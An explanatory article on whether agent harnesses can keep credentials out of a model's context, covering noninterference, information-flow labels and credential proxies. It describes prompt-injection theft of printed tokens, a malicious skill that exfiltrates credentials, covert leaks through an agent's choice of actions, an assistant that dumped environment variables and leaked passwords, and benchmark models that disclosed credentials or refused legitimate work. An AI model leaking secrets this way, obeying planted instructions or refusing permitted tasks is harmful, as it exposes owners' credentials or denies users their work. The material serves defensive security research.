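# Can an agent harness guarantee that secrets never reach the model's context?

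## Agents, tool results and the places a secret can be

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, for instance by running commands, editing files and calling online services. The model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. Many tasks need a secret, which is a value that grants access, such as a password, API key, access token or private key.

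A careful developer keeps secrets out of the model's instructions, but the model also reads the output of the commands it runs, and a command that can use a secret can usually print it too. What a harness can guarantee about secrets therefore depends mostly on whether it can keep them out of that output.

### One pass through the agent loop

Suppose an agent deploys a website. The hosting service accepts uploads from anyone with a valid access token. The developer has put that token in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to programs running in a session. The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine, and the project folder there contains a deploy script. The user asks the agent to publish the new version of the site. Neither that message nor the harness's instructions contain the token.

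What happens next follows a pattern that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness joins its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message into a prompt, and sends the prompt to the model.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call. Here it requests a run of the deploy script.
3. The harness runs the script in the sandbox. The script takes the token from the environment, uploads the site and prints a few lines.
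4. The harness appends those lines to the prompt and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model answers the user instead of calling another tool. The model's context is all the text it receives in a query, including earlier tool results.

The model never runs anything. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out, the application around it decides whether to execute a requested call. They treat a tool $f$ as a function

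$$[\![f]\!]: \mathcal{D} \times str^* \to \mathcal{D} \times str$$

which takes the state of the outside world, $\mathcal{D}$, and some text arguments, and yields a changed state and a string. For the deploy script the changed state is the new website, and the string is whatever the script printed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of how the company that makes the Claude models runs agents for its customers, gives its tools nearly the same interface: a name and an input go in, a string comes out. Nothing in a plain string marks one stretch of it as a token and the rest as harmless. The simplest agent in Costa and colleagues' model just adds the whole string to the conversation.

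Codex resends the full conversation with each query, so that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. If a script prints a secret token during the third tool call, the token stays in the model's input from the fourth query until the harness shortens the history. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user.

### Errors and debug output

When the deployment works, the script prints the site's address, which is harmless. But suppose that the script's author, while tracking down a bug, added a line that prints the whole request, including the token, when the upload fails. This is merely untidy if only the author sees the terminal. If an agent runs the script, the output enters the model's context, and the token leaks without any attack.

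*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the leaks it catalogues to this mismatch. Skills are downloadable packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Developers print sensitive values while testing skills on their own machines and forget to remove the print statements before publishing the code. The harness then captures the output and puts it into the context. Sometimes the agent itself retrieves secrets. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords.

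A harness could drop error output, but agents need it to recover from failures. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has two kinds of error. According to its *Errors* page, the model reads tool errors and recovers from them, but never sees protocol errors. The designers later reclassified messages about badly formed input from protocol errors to tool errors. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the proposal for this change, argues that a model with the message in its context can correct the call and finish the task without human help. Anthropic's hosted agents treat even the loss of an entire container this way. The harness reports the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude can decide to try again.

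A status code alone can reveal information about a secret. If the deploy script prints nothing but returns a code that means "token rejected", the model's context now contains a fact about the token, though none of its characters. Whether this counts as a leak depends on the definition of secrecy. Under noninterference, the strictest definition, it does.

### Where the token can be

By the time the script finishes, the token or a copy of it can be in seven places: the prompt, the sandbox, the harness, a vault outside the sandbox, the remote service, the session log and the model provider's systems.

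A secret gets into the prompt if the user pastes it there, or if it is in a project file that the harness loads along with its instructions. Developers can avoid both, and products let them put secrets in the sandbox instead. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables* describes environment variables that the scripts and tools of its Copilot agent can use. Kiro's *Environment Variables* page, for a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, says that Kiro stores secrets in encrypted form and exposes them as environment variables while a task runs. The same page warns that the agent may pass these secrets on through code changes, logs or external requests. Encrypting them in storage doesn't prevent this, because the script needs the readable value. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* guide says that code the agent writes can read any credentials in its environment, including those just retrieved from a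 secrets manager.

Inside the sandbox, the token may also be in a configuration file, the captured output of a command or a temporary file that the script left behind. Some tools run outside the sandbox. Bolin writes that Codex confines only its own shell tool, and that tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

The harness can hold the token and pass it to a tool when the tool needs it. Alternatively, the token can stay in a separate store called a vault, and a credential proxy attaches it to the agent's outgoing requests. Anthropic adopted vaults for its hosted agents after an earlier design kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude generated.

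In all of these arrangements, the hosting service has to receive the token to check it. If the service rejects a request and returns an error page that includes the full request, the token can end up in a tool result even though it was stored in a vault.

The session log is the easiest of the seven places to forget. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes everything that passes through a tool to a plain-text transcript on the user's disk, and Anthropic states in its documentation that a credential printed by a command ends up in that file. Only the operating system's file permissions protect it. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. A secret can also stay in the log after it leaves the model's context, because trimming old tool results from the model's input to save room does not by itself remove them from the log.

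Finally, each query sends the context to the model provider, unless the model runs on the user's own hardware. Anthropic's *Data usage* page lists a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers and five years for consumers who let the company train on their data. A user who reports the failed deployment with the feedback command sends a copy of the whole conversation, which Anthropic also keeps for five years. Some organisations can arrange for no retention, with exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention* page, the company may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, and its newest models, the Fable series, require retention by default.

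Practice at less careful AI providers may not match stated policies. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI services. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that each secret went to one provider, once, so any attempt to use it showed where it had leaked. Strangers used some of the secrets, including credentials for Amazon's cloud, according to BagheeraAltered (2026) in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that attackers used secrets sent to three providers, including some from prompts with a zero-retention flag. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, has since removed three providers.

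### Two promises

A harness might guarantee that the token never enters the model's context, or that the token never reaches an unauthorised party. These guarantees are easy to confuse, but either can hold while the other fails. Security engineers ordinarily call the second one confidentiality, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as access for authorised entities only.

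An attacker can steal the token even if it never enters the model's context. Chen and colleagues found a marketplace skill, since removed, that advertised weather forecasts but ran a script that read the user's credentials file and sent it to an attacker's address. The model needed to see only the weather. Likewise, a deploy script that relied on a tampered software library could send the token to an attacker and print only "deployed". A harness that searched every line of output for the token would not find it.

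A secret can also enter the model's context without reaching anyone who shouldn't have it. The script prints the token, the model reads it, and the job ends without the token going any further. That may be luck, but a harness can also work towards it. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, can admit confidential data to the context, mark the context as confidential from then on, and block any tool call that would send the data to someone without permission to read it. Its guarantee assumes that adversaries cannot observe the queries to the model or its responses. That assumption is reasonable for some providers, but the Dragos experiment suggests that it was false for others.

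When an outside provider runs the model, any token that enters the context also reaches that provider. If the token's owner never authorised the provider to hold it, both promises are broken at once.

### What follows once the model has read it

Most token owners ultimately want to keep the token from unauthorised parties. They also have reason to keep it out of the model's context, because anything the model writes after reading the token may contain it. Programming languages, type systems and access controls regulate where data can go in ordinary software, but Kim and colleagues write that data in an agent can flow from any input to any output, including replies to the user and later tool calls. The deploying agent might copy the token into a settings file and commit the file to a public repository, or quote it in a bug report about the failed upload. It could do so without any malicious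 input, since Costa and colleagues observe that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trustworthy.

The token can also persist through compaction, in which the harness replaces a conversation that has grown too long for the model with something shorter. Early versions of Codex had the model write a summary, which could include the token. Codex now receives a list that includes an encrypted item preserving the model's understanding of the conversation. The harness cannot read this item, so it cannot search it for the token.

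An attacker can also steer what the model does with what it reads. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the agent will retrieve, such as a web page, document or email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Instructions and data reach the model as one run of text, and models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from planted ones. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved (The Decoder, *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*), and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre regards it as a design limitation that a patch could not remove (Assured Intelligence, 2026). The planted text need not come from criminals. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, which it had used as a measure against abuse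 (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026).

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that a credential printed early in a conversation is exposed to any injection that arrives later in the same conversation. For example, a failed deployment can print a token in the morning with no attacker involved, and an injection can steal it in the afternoon, when the agent opens a web page to look up the error.

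The benchmark *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether models refuse to hand over credentials when they receive deceptive requests and phishing messages, and every model tested disclosed some. Claude Opus 4.8 had a leak rate of 31.2% in the directed setting and 1.8% in the autonomous setting, where no one explicitly asked the agent to authenticate. But its rate of false refusals rose from 6.6% in the directed setting to 88.3% in the autonomous one, so much of the improvement may have come from refusing legitimate work.

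## Noninterference and what it would demand of an agent

A model that usually refuses to hand over credentials doesn't guarantee secrecy, because an attacker can keep trying. A guarantee has to hold whatever the model does, so its definition of a leak can refer only to the secret and what someone can observe. Computer scientists developed such definitions in the 1970s and 1980s for classified files on shared computers.

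### Labels and the flows they permit

Access controls of that period controlled who could open a file, but not where its contents went afterwards. A program with permission to read a secret file and write a public one could copy one into the other. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, attached a label to every file, variable and user. A flow relation, now usually written $\sqsubseteq$, defines the permitted flows, where $A \sqsubseteq B$ means that information labelled $A$ may flow into something labelled $B$. A combining operation, $\sqcup$, gives the label of a value computed from several others. The system is secure if no sequence of operations can produce a flow that the relation forbids.

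Denning derived the structure of the labels from the need for consistency. If a program may copy $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, it can copy $a$ to $c$, so the relation must permit that flow too. A value computed from $a$ and $b$ must carry a label at least as restrictive as each of theirs, but no more restrictive than the two together require, so its label $A \sqcup B$ is the least upper bound, or join, of $A$ and $B$. With finitely many labels and a lowest one for public constants, the labels form a lattice.

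The smallest useful lattice has two labels, $L$ for public and $H$ for secret, with $L \sqsubseteq H$ but not the reverse. In the deployment example, the token has the label $H$ and the site's address has the label $L$. A log line containing both has the label $L \sqcup H = H$. Labels combine the same way in richer lattices. Costa and colleagues also use sets of authorised readers as labels. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a text that draws on both.

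### What noninterference means

A lattice states which flows are allowed. It does not define what it means for no information to flow at all. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied a definition. They modelled a system as a machine whose users issue commands. Each command changes the machine's state, and an output function determines what each user sees in each state. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands from various users, $[\![w]\!]_u$ what user $u$ sees after it, and $p_G(w)$ the same sequence with every command from the group $G$ deleted. The group $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if

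$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![p_G(w)]\!]_u \quad \text{for every sequence } w \text{ and every } u \in G'.$$

In other words, if someone deleted everything the members of $G$ did, the members of $G'$ would see no difference. The definition assumes that the output function covers everything users receive from the system. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may also learn things in other ways, but leave those out.

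Their machine always starts in the same state, so a secret can enter only through a command. An agent's token is usually in place before the first command, in an environment variable or a vault, and it is easier to compare two starting states. Two states are low-equivalent if they agree on everything public:

$$s_1 =_L s_2 \iff \text{for every } x \text{ with label } L,\; s_1(x) = s_2(x).$$

Noninterference then requires that runs from low-equivalent states look the same to an observer who sees only public data. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write one version of this requirement as

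$$t[0] =_L t'[0] \implies t \approx_L t'$$

for every pair of runs $t$ and $t'$ of the system, where $t[0]$ is the first state of $t$ and $\approx_L$ means that the observer cannot tell the runs apart.

The definition does not specify the observer. Expressing the guarantee that the token never enters the model's context requires treating the context as the observer, so the token is labeled $H$ and everything the model receives is labeled $L$.

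### Two runs of the deployment

Suppose the deployment runs twice, with token $k_A$ in run A and token $k_B$ in run B. Everything else is the same, including the project folder, the user's message, the harness's instructions and the model. Suppose also, for now, that the model always gives the same response to the same context.

Neither prompt contains the token, so the model starts both runs with the same context and requests the same call, which runs the deploy script. If the harness returns the same result in both runs, the next contexts and requests are also the same. The contexts therefore stay identical throughout if and only if every tool result is identical.

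A guarantee from the harness should not depend on which calls the model happens to choose, since a prompt injection may choose them. Write $r(a, k)$ for the result that the harness returns for a call $a$ when the token is $k$ and the history is the same. The condition is then

$$r(a, k_A) = r(a, k_B) \quad \text{for every permitted call } a \text{ and all tokens } k_A, k_B.$$

Keeping the token out of the prompt establishes only the first step of this argument. If even one permitted command can read the token and print it, the equation fails for that command, so a clean prompt is no guarantee. A well-behaved model may never issue the command, but then the secret's safety depends on the model's behavior. Masking exact copies of the token doesn't restore the equation, because the output can still depend on the token in other ways, such as by revealing its length.

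The condition holds if the sandbox contains neither the token nor anything computed from it, and if replies from outside services do not depend on the token's value. Every command then has the same inputs in both runs. If either requirement fails, a command could print what it finds in the sandbox or a reply that varies with the token. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, includes replies in its principle of secure information flow. Under that principle, even when a request is valid, the trusted part of the system must check that the reply contains no secret data that the untrusted part is not allowed to see.

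A credential proxy meets the requirement on the sandbox, but even an ideal one, which never reveals the token and never fails, does not satisfy the strict definition. This is true even if the hosting service never repeats the token in a reply. If the service has $k_A$ on file but not $k_B$, it accepts the upload in run A, and the script prints the site's address. In run B it refuses the upload and the script prints "token rejected", so the two contexts differ.

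This failure is less alarming than a printed token. The reply reveals one bit, which is whether the stored token is valid. If the agent cannot choose which token the proxy attaches, asking again yields the same bit, and that bit reveals almost nothing about the characters of a long random token. A weaker definition could compare only runs in which both tokens are valid. The ideal proxy would then pass, as long as the replies didn't differ in some other way, such as by including the token's expiry date. But someone has to decide that validity may be public, and that decision is already declassification, the deliberate release of information derived from a secret. Goguen and Meseguer's definition can allow such exceptions by exempting a chosen set of commands, so that one group affects another only through those commands.

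### Information that nobody copied

Denning's distinction between explicit and implicit flows explains how the word "rejected" can carry information about the token. In an explicit flow, a statement transfers data directly, as when a script prints the token. In an implicit flow, a value determines whether a statement runs. Denning's example is

$$\textbf{if } a = 0 \textbf{ then } b := 0$$

where $b$ starts out different from zero. Anyone who inspects $b$ afterwards knows whether $a$ was zero. This is true even if the assignment never ran, because an unchanged $b$ means that $a$ was not zero. Similarly, if an agent files a public support request whenever the hosting service rejects its token, the absence of a request is informative too.

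Software that updates labels while a program runs can easily miss this. Denning discusses a short program by Fenton in which a public variable ends up equal to a secret one while keeping its public label. The program uses an intermediate variable, whose label rises only if a certain assignment runs. When the assignment does not run, the variable still reflects the secret, but its label does not change. Denning proposed having a compiler find such assignments in advance and insert the missing label updates.

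Half a century later, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found the same gap in CaMeL, which defends against prompt injection by running model-written plans in an interpreter that tracks labels. CaMeL blocks a plan from sending an email inside a branch that depends on a secret. But if the branch would only change a variable and the plan skips that branch, the variable stays public and a later step can act on it.

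Enforcing a security policy can itself leak secrets. Denning observed that a program could communicate a secret number by attempting that many forbidden operations, if someone could read the record of aborted attempts. An agent harness that reports "blocked by policy" as a tool error puts such a record into the model's context. If the decision to block depends on a secret, the error can reveal information about that secret to the model.

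### Why one run cannot settle the question

Run A's context contains a web address and a message that the deployment worked, and neither looks harmful on its own. Only a comparison with run B shows that the message depended on the token.

Many security rules apply to single runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Anyone with a complete record of one run can check whether it followed the rule. They call such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the sequence of states in a run. Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether it allows one run depends on which other runs the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties, and credit McLean with the first formal treatment of security policies as properties of such sets.

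A harness usually has access only to the run in progress. A monitor that watches this run and stops it before a bad step can enforce the rule about files and the network, but it cannot decide exactly whether the system satisfies noninterference. It can enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference, but that rule also stops some runs that would have leaked nothing.

Testing has a similar limit. A developer could run the deployment twice, with a different secret token each time, and compare the tool results. If the results differ when everything else, including the clock and the model's random choices, is the same, the system violates noninterference. If they match, the developer knows only that those two tokens produced the same results for that sequence of calls.

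Random choices also complicate the definition. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so a definition that considers only which outputs are possible accepts the system. But a system that always outputs the secret bit also fits this description. Language models usually sample their responses, so a sound definition for agents has to compare how probable the outcomes are, not just which ones are possible.

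### Time and runs that never finish

Most definitions of secrecy leave some channels out. Denning excluded covert channels, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets. Many definitions are also termination-insensitive, which means a secret may influence whether a program finishes, but nothing else the observer can see.

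Agent harnesses can turn these excluded channels into ordinary text. Suppose the deploy script hangs when the service rejects the token. In theory the program never finishes, but the harness may stop it after a time limit and return "timed out", which the model reads like any other result. Similarly, a harness that reports how long each command took puts timing into the model's context. Even if the harness reports neither, the agent may be able to run a command that reads the clock. A proof that ignores time and termination therefore covers the model's context only if the harness also denies the model these reports and access to clocks.

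### Explicit secrecy

So far the observer has been the model's context. For the promise to keep the token from unauthorised parties, the observer is an outsider who sees whatever the agent's tools make public. Strict noninterference is impractical here too. The deployed website is public, and whether the new version appears depends on whether the token was valid, so an agent that satisfied the definition could not use the token for its intended purpose.

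Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool that may write public data after it has called any tool that may read secret data. They propose enforcing explicit secrecy instead, a weaker property that they say many systems have adopted, including web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks data flow on Android phones.

Their definition describes an agent at any moment by the state $\sigma$ of its planner (the part of the harness that decides what to do next), the latest message $m$, and the store $d$ of data that tools read and write. Each step also produces a function $g$ that records its effect on the store. For a call to a tool $f$ with arguments $args$, $g(d)$ is the store that results from running $f$ with those arguments on $d$. Steps that call no tool leave the store unchanged. For a longer run, $g$ combines the effects of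 all its steps. The pair $(\sigma, m)$ satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every store $d_1$, whenever

$$(\sigma, m, d_1) \xrightarrow{\;g\;}{}^{*} (\sigma', m', d_1'),$$

then

$$g(d_1) =_L g(d_2) \quad \text{for every } d_2 \text{ with } d_1 =_L d_2.$$

The important difference between noninterference and explicit secrecy is in the second run. Under noninterference, the agent chooses its calls again, so it may react differently to a different token. Explicit secrecy replays the first run's calls in the same order on the second store and compares only the resulting public data.

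Suppose the deploy script copies the token into a page of the website. The replay puts a different token on the page, so the script fails the test. Now suppose the agent calls one tool to post "deployed" if the upload worked, and a different tool to post "failed" if it did not. Each sequence of calls posts the same word with either token, so the agent passes, although every reader learns whether the token was valid.

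The formula also misses secrets that pass through the model. A call's arguments are already fixed text when the agent makes the call. If one call brings the token into the context and the model writes it into the next call's arguments, $g$ appears to treat the token as a constant, and the replay produces the same public data on both stores. This flow has to be stopped by the labels that Costa and colleagues attach to the context and to tool arguments. For this part of their analysis, they also assume that the model is a deterministic function, but deployed models usually sample their outputs.

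Costa and colleagues describe the information that can escape through an agent's choice of actions as limited. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and that leaks through control can then be made efficient. Simple arithmetic supports their objection. A sequence of $n$ choices among $k$ permitted actions can carry up to $n \log_2 k$ bits, so forty choices among eight actions could carry 120 bits, nearly the content of a 128-bit key. Since an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task, the leak is small only if something limits how far secrets can influence its choices.

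### A noninterference theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues show that a flexible agent can satisfy a much stronger property than explicit secrecy. Their small programming language, LLMbda, is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language built from functions. A program in LLMbda can send a message to a model, receive the response, clear the conversation or branch off a temporary copy of it. The response may be code, which the interpreter then runs.

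Every value carries a label. The conversation has one too, which is the join of the labels of all messages sent so far. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current point in the program, which records any secrets that influenced the decision to run the code at that point. If a response comes from a conversation labelled secret, code in that response runs under the secret label.

In one of the paper's examples of how this catches implicit flows, a program sends the model an extra message only if a secret value is true. The interpreter stops the run at that message because the conversation was public and would have stayed public if the secret had been false. Raising the conversation's label only in the run that sends the message would recreate Fenton's problem.

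The theorem concerns an observer at some level $m$, who sees every value whose label may flow to $m$. Two programs are indistinguishable to this observer, written $e_0 \sim_m e_1$, if they differ only inside values with hidden labels. Two conversations are indistinguishable if they are identical or if both have hidden labels. Running a program gives a probability for each possible final conversation and result. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the run never finishes or that the interpreter stops it. Write $[\![pc \vdash C, e]\!]_m$ for these probabilities when program $e$ starts with conversation $C$ and program-point label $pc$, after grouping together the outcomes that the observer cannot tell apart. Theorem 1 states that for every level $m$,

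$$C_0 \sim_m C_1 \;\wedge\; e_0 \sim_m e_1 \;\implies\; [\![pc \vdash C_0, e_0]\!]_m \smile [\![pc \vdash C_1, e_1]\!]_m.$$

The symbol $\smile$ means "compatible". Two sets of probabilities are compatible if a third set can give every outcome at least as much probability as either of them does and still add up to no more than one. Suppose that with one token a program reports "deployed" with probability 0.9 and otherwise never finishes. With another token it reports "deployed" with probability 0.8 and "failed" with probability 0.1. These are compatible, because 0.9 for "deployed" and 0.1 for "failed" cover both and add up to one. If the second token gave 0.6 and 0.4, they would not be compatible, because the third set would need at least 0.9 and 0.4, which add up to 1.3.

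Garby and colleagues call the property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. For programs that always finish, it requires the probabilities to be equal. For programs that might not finish, it requires the statistical distance between the two sets of outcomes to be at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the compatible example above, both the distance and the limit are 0.1.

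The proof constructs the covering set with a second way of running programs, which stops any computation as soon as its label becomes hidden and returns a dummy value instead. This version reaches each visible outcome at least as often as the real one. Because it never reads a secret, it gives the same probabilities for both tokens. The proof assistant Lean has checked the full proof, and the interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean.

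The theorem allows the model to be any fixed function from conversations to probabilities of responses. It holds however the interpreter parses those responses, so an attacker gains nothing by making the model produce strange code. It does assume that all data sources are inside the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation. In the deployment example, the developer would have to represent the hosting service within LLMbda and label its replies correctly. Theorem 1 covers programs without endorsement, the deliberate treatment of untrusted data as trusted. A companion theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets.

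Termination-insensitivity matters more in an agent than in a program that runs once. Stopping a run can reveal one bit of a secret. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's retry loop sits outside its label-tracking interpreter, and repeated attempts can therefore reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. They put their own agent's retry loop inside LLMbda, where labels persist between attempts. An operator who wrapped that program in a restart script could reintroduce the problem.

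The theorem also does not by itself keep the token out of the model's context. A program may send a secret value to the model. The conversation is then labeled secret and counts as hidden from public observers, although the model's provider receives every word. To treat the context as a public observer, the programmer would have to check that each message is labeled public before sending it. The theorem would then imply that the contents of the conversation do not depend on the token, except through whether the run finishes. But the hosting service's reply depends on the token, so a correct label would keep that reply out of the conversation, and the agent could upload the site without ever learning whether the upload had worked.

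Whether an agent remains useful under such restrictions is partly an empirical question. Garby and colleagues tested their agent, Randori, on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model and no attack, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policy checks on. It also resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. These results weaken the case that strict tracking must make an agent much less useful, but Randori's completion rate depended partly on endorsement. Without it, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The tasks that needed endorsement involved acting on the contents of untrusted files. They did not test whether an agent can work without seeing replies that depend on a credential, so the objection that Costa and colleagues raise still applies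 to secrets.

Both groups accept that useful agents need exceptions to noninterference, but they put them in different places. Explicit secrecy exempts every choice of action, whether or not anyone considered what it might reveal. LLMbda tracks those choices and requires the programmer to write each exception into the code, where a reviewer can find it.

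## Credential proxies and vaults

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Docker all offer credential proxies, so that commands in the sandbox have no token to print. But a proxy that only edits outgoing requests doesn't remove secrets from the service's reply.

### One request, step by step

Before the deployment starts, the developer stores the hosting service's token in a vault, along with the name of an environment variable and a list of hosts that may receive the token. In the sandbox, the variable contains a placeholder that is useless on its own. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* and OpenAI's vault guide describe nearly the same arrangement. The upload then goes through seven steps.

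| Step | What happens | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The deploy script puts the placeholder in a request header and sends the request | Outgoing path |
| 2 | The proxy intercepts the request and checks the destination against the token's host list | Outgoing path |
| 3 | The proxy fetches the token from the vault | Outgoing path |
| 4 | The proxy replaces the placeholder with the token | Outgoing path, if the proxy does this only in permitted parts of the request |
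| 5 | The proxy forwards the request over an encrypted connection | Outgoing path |
| 6 | The hosting service checks the token and replies | Nothing |
| 7 | The proxy returns the reply to the script, and whatever the script prints enters the model's context | Nothing, unless the proxy filters replies |

A script that prints the variable prints only the placeholder, so the token stays out of that tool result. HTTPS encrypts headers, so the sandbox's encrypted connection has to end at the proxy, which edits the request and sends it to the service over a second connection. The proxy therefore receives every reply unencrypted and could inspect it, but many proxies don't.

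The protection depends largely on which hosts may receive the secret. OpenAI keeps two lists, one of hosts that the sandbox may contact and one of hosts that may receive the secret. A host that is only on the first list gets the placeholder. Anthropic also lets developers set a secret to "unrestricted", in which case the environment's network policy is the only limit on where the secret can go, according to its API reference. If that policy is also unrestricted, any server that receives a request containing the placeholder gets the real token.

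Anthropic lets developers restrict the replacement to request headers. It considers request bodies riskier because agents often build them from the content they are working on. If an agent quoted its environment variables in a bug report to a permitted host, a proxy that also edits bodies would publish the real token. Unless the developer specifies otherwise when creating a credential, replacement applies to both headers and bodies.

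A program in the sandbox that has only a placeholder cannot compute anything from the real secret. Some services, including Amazon's cloud, require a signature that the client calculates from its key, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such keys in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operations that need them.

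Anthropic says the replacement works only on outgoing requests. When a program uses a stored secret to get a temporary session token, that token arrives unredacted in the sandbox, where any command can print it. Anthropic recommends that developers make this exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that masks recognisable copies of some secrets in replies, but Docker warns that this filter cannot guarantee secrecy.

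### Placeholders, sidecars and brokers

The published designs differ in how much they leave to the agent. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, Claude calls tools that use the Model Context Protocol through a dedicated proxy, so these tools need no placeholder. Anthropic says the proxy receives a token tied to the session, uses it to find the right credentials in the vault, and then calls the outside service itself, so even the harness never receives the credentials. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the vault encrypts credentials before storing them and requires a signed request to release them. For command-line programs, which usually expect a key in an environment variable, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced placeholders.

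Docker's sandboxes and their proxy both run on the user's own computer. The agent sees a fixed marker, which Docker calls a sentinel value, in place of the key. For most services the proxy recognises the destination and overwrites the authentication header without looking for the marker. Google's version works similarly. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, gives GitHub's command-line program a dummy token so that it will start, and the proxy writes the real one into requests to GitHub. In this example the sandbox may contact any host on the internet, but only GitHub's two addresses receive the real token.

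Developers can weaken these protections. Docker's proxy normally hides tokens that a service issues during sign-in, but one setting turns this off and sends the real token into the sandbox.

In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) designed a proxy for nine agents at a healthcare technology company after an audit found keys scattered across their machines. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys, and two other configuration files holding credentials were readable by every user on their machines. The proxy is a sidecar, a second container that runs next to the agent's. The agent sends an ordinary request to a local address, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards it. The sidecar also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests.

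Maiti's abstract describes the architecture as deployed, but a later section calls it the "current migration target". The most recent machines in the paper's fleet history still stored credentials in files with restricted permissions. The paper's 90 days of operational experience are therefore better evidence for its diagnosis of the problem than for the sidecar, for which Maiti reports no test results.

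*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) leaves the agent with the least control. A trusted local program, the broker, performs the whole action. The agent first declares what it wants to do, such as sending a POST request to one address. If the policy allows this, the broker issues a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and number of calls. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the request's method, host, path, size and headers, then compares the structure of its body with an approved schema. The broker adds the secret only after these checks pass. For SSH, the standard protocol for running commands on remote machines, the broker accepts only commands that fit an approved template and checks the remote machine's cryptographic identity.

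CapSeal has four security goals:

- The agent never obtains the secret or a working equivalent, such as a reusable session token.
- Every action stays within the policy.
- Nobody can replay a captured request in another session.
- The audit log reveals tampering.

The first goal is stricter than Anthropic's promise for placeholders because it also covers session tokens that a service returns. But all four goals depend on Jin and colleagues' assumptions that the broker, its policy engine, the secret store and the audit system are trustworthy, that the operating system keeps processes apart, and that the attacker has no administrator access to the machine. They exclude side channels. They also allow the attacker to control remote services, and a hostile service could return the secret in an altered form. The first goal then depends on how well the broker removes secrets from its replies.

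Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. When scripted prompts asked for an API key, both of those systems revealed it every time, and CapSeal never did. This follows almost directly from CapSeal's design, because the agent has no key to reveal. The other tests are less informative because no system, including the two without CapSeal's broker, leaked an SSH key or made an unauthorised call. The test for unauthorised calls therefore gives no evidence that CapSeal's policy checks prevented anything. Its reported confidence interval, 0 to 3.7%, corresponds to about 100 trials. CapSeal added little delay, with a median of 0.15 milliseconds for a web request and 0.21 for an SSH command over an open connection.

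### Where the git token is

A coding agent needs a token to download a private repository and push changes to it. According to Anthropic's engineering account of Managed Agents, the system uses the token to copy the repository while the sandbox starts, then connects the token to the local git remote, the setting that tells git where to push and pull. The agent can then use git without handling the token. The account doesn't make clear whether the token itself is stored in the sandbox, although the design's stated purpose is to make tokens unreachable from there.

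*The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that tokens for GitHub repositories are stored in a separate vault, and that a proxy fetches and decrypts them on demand. Anthropic's current reference page, *Accessing GitHub*, says that the token is used to clone and push and that API responses do not include it, but does not specify where the token is during a session.

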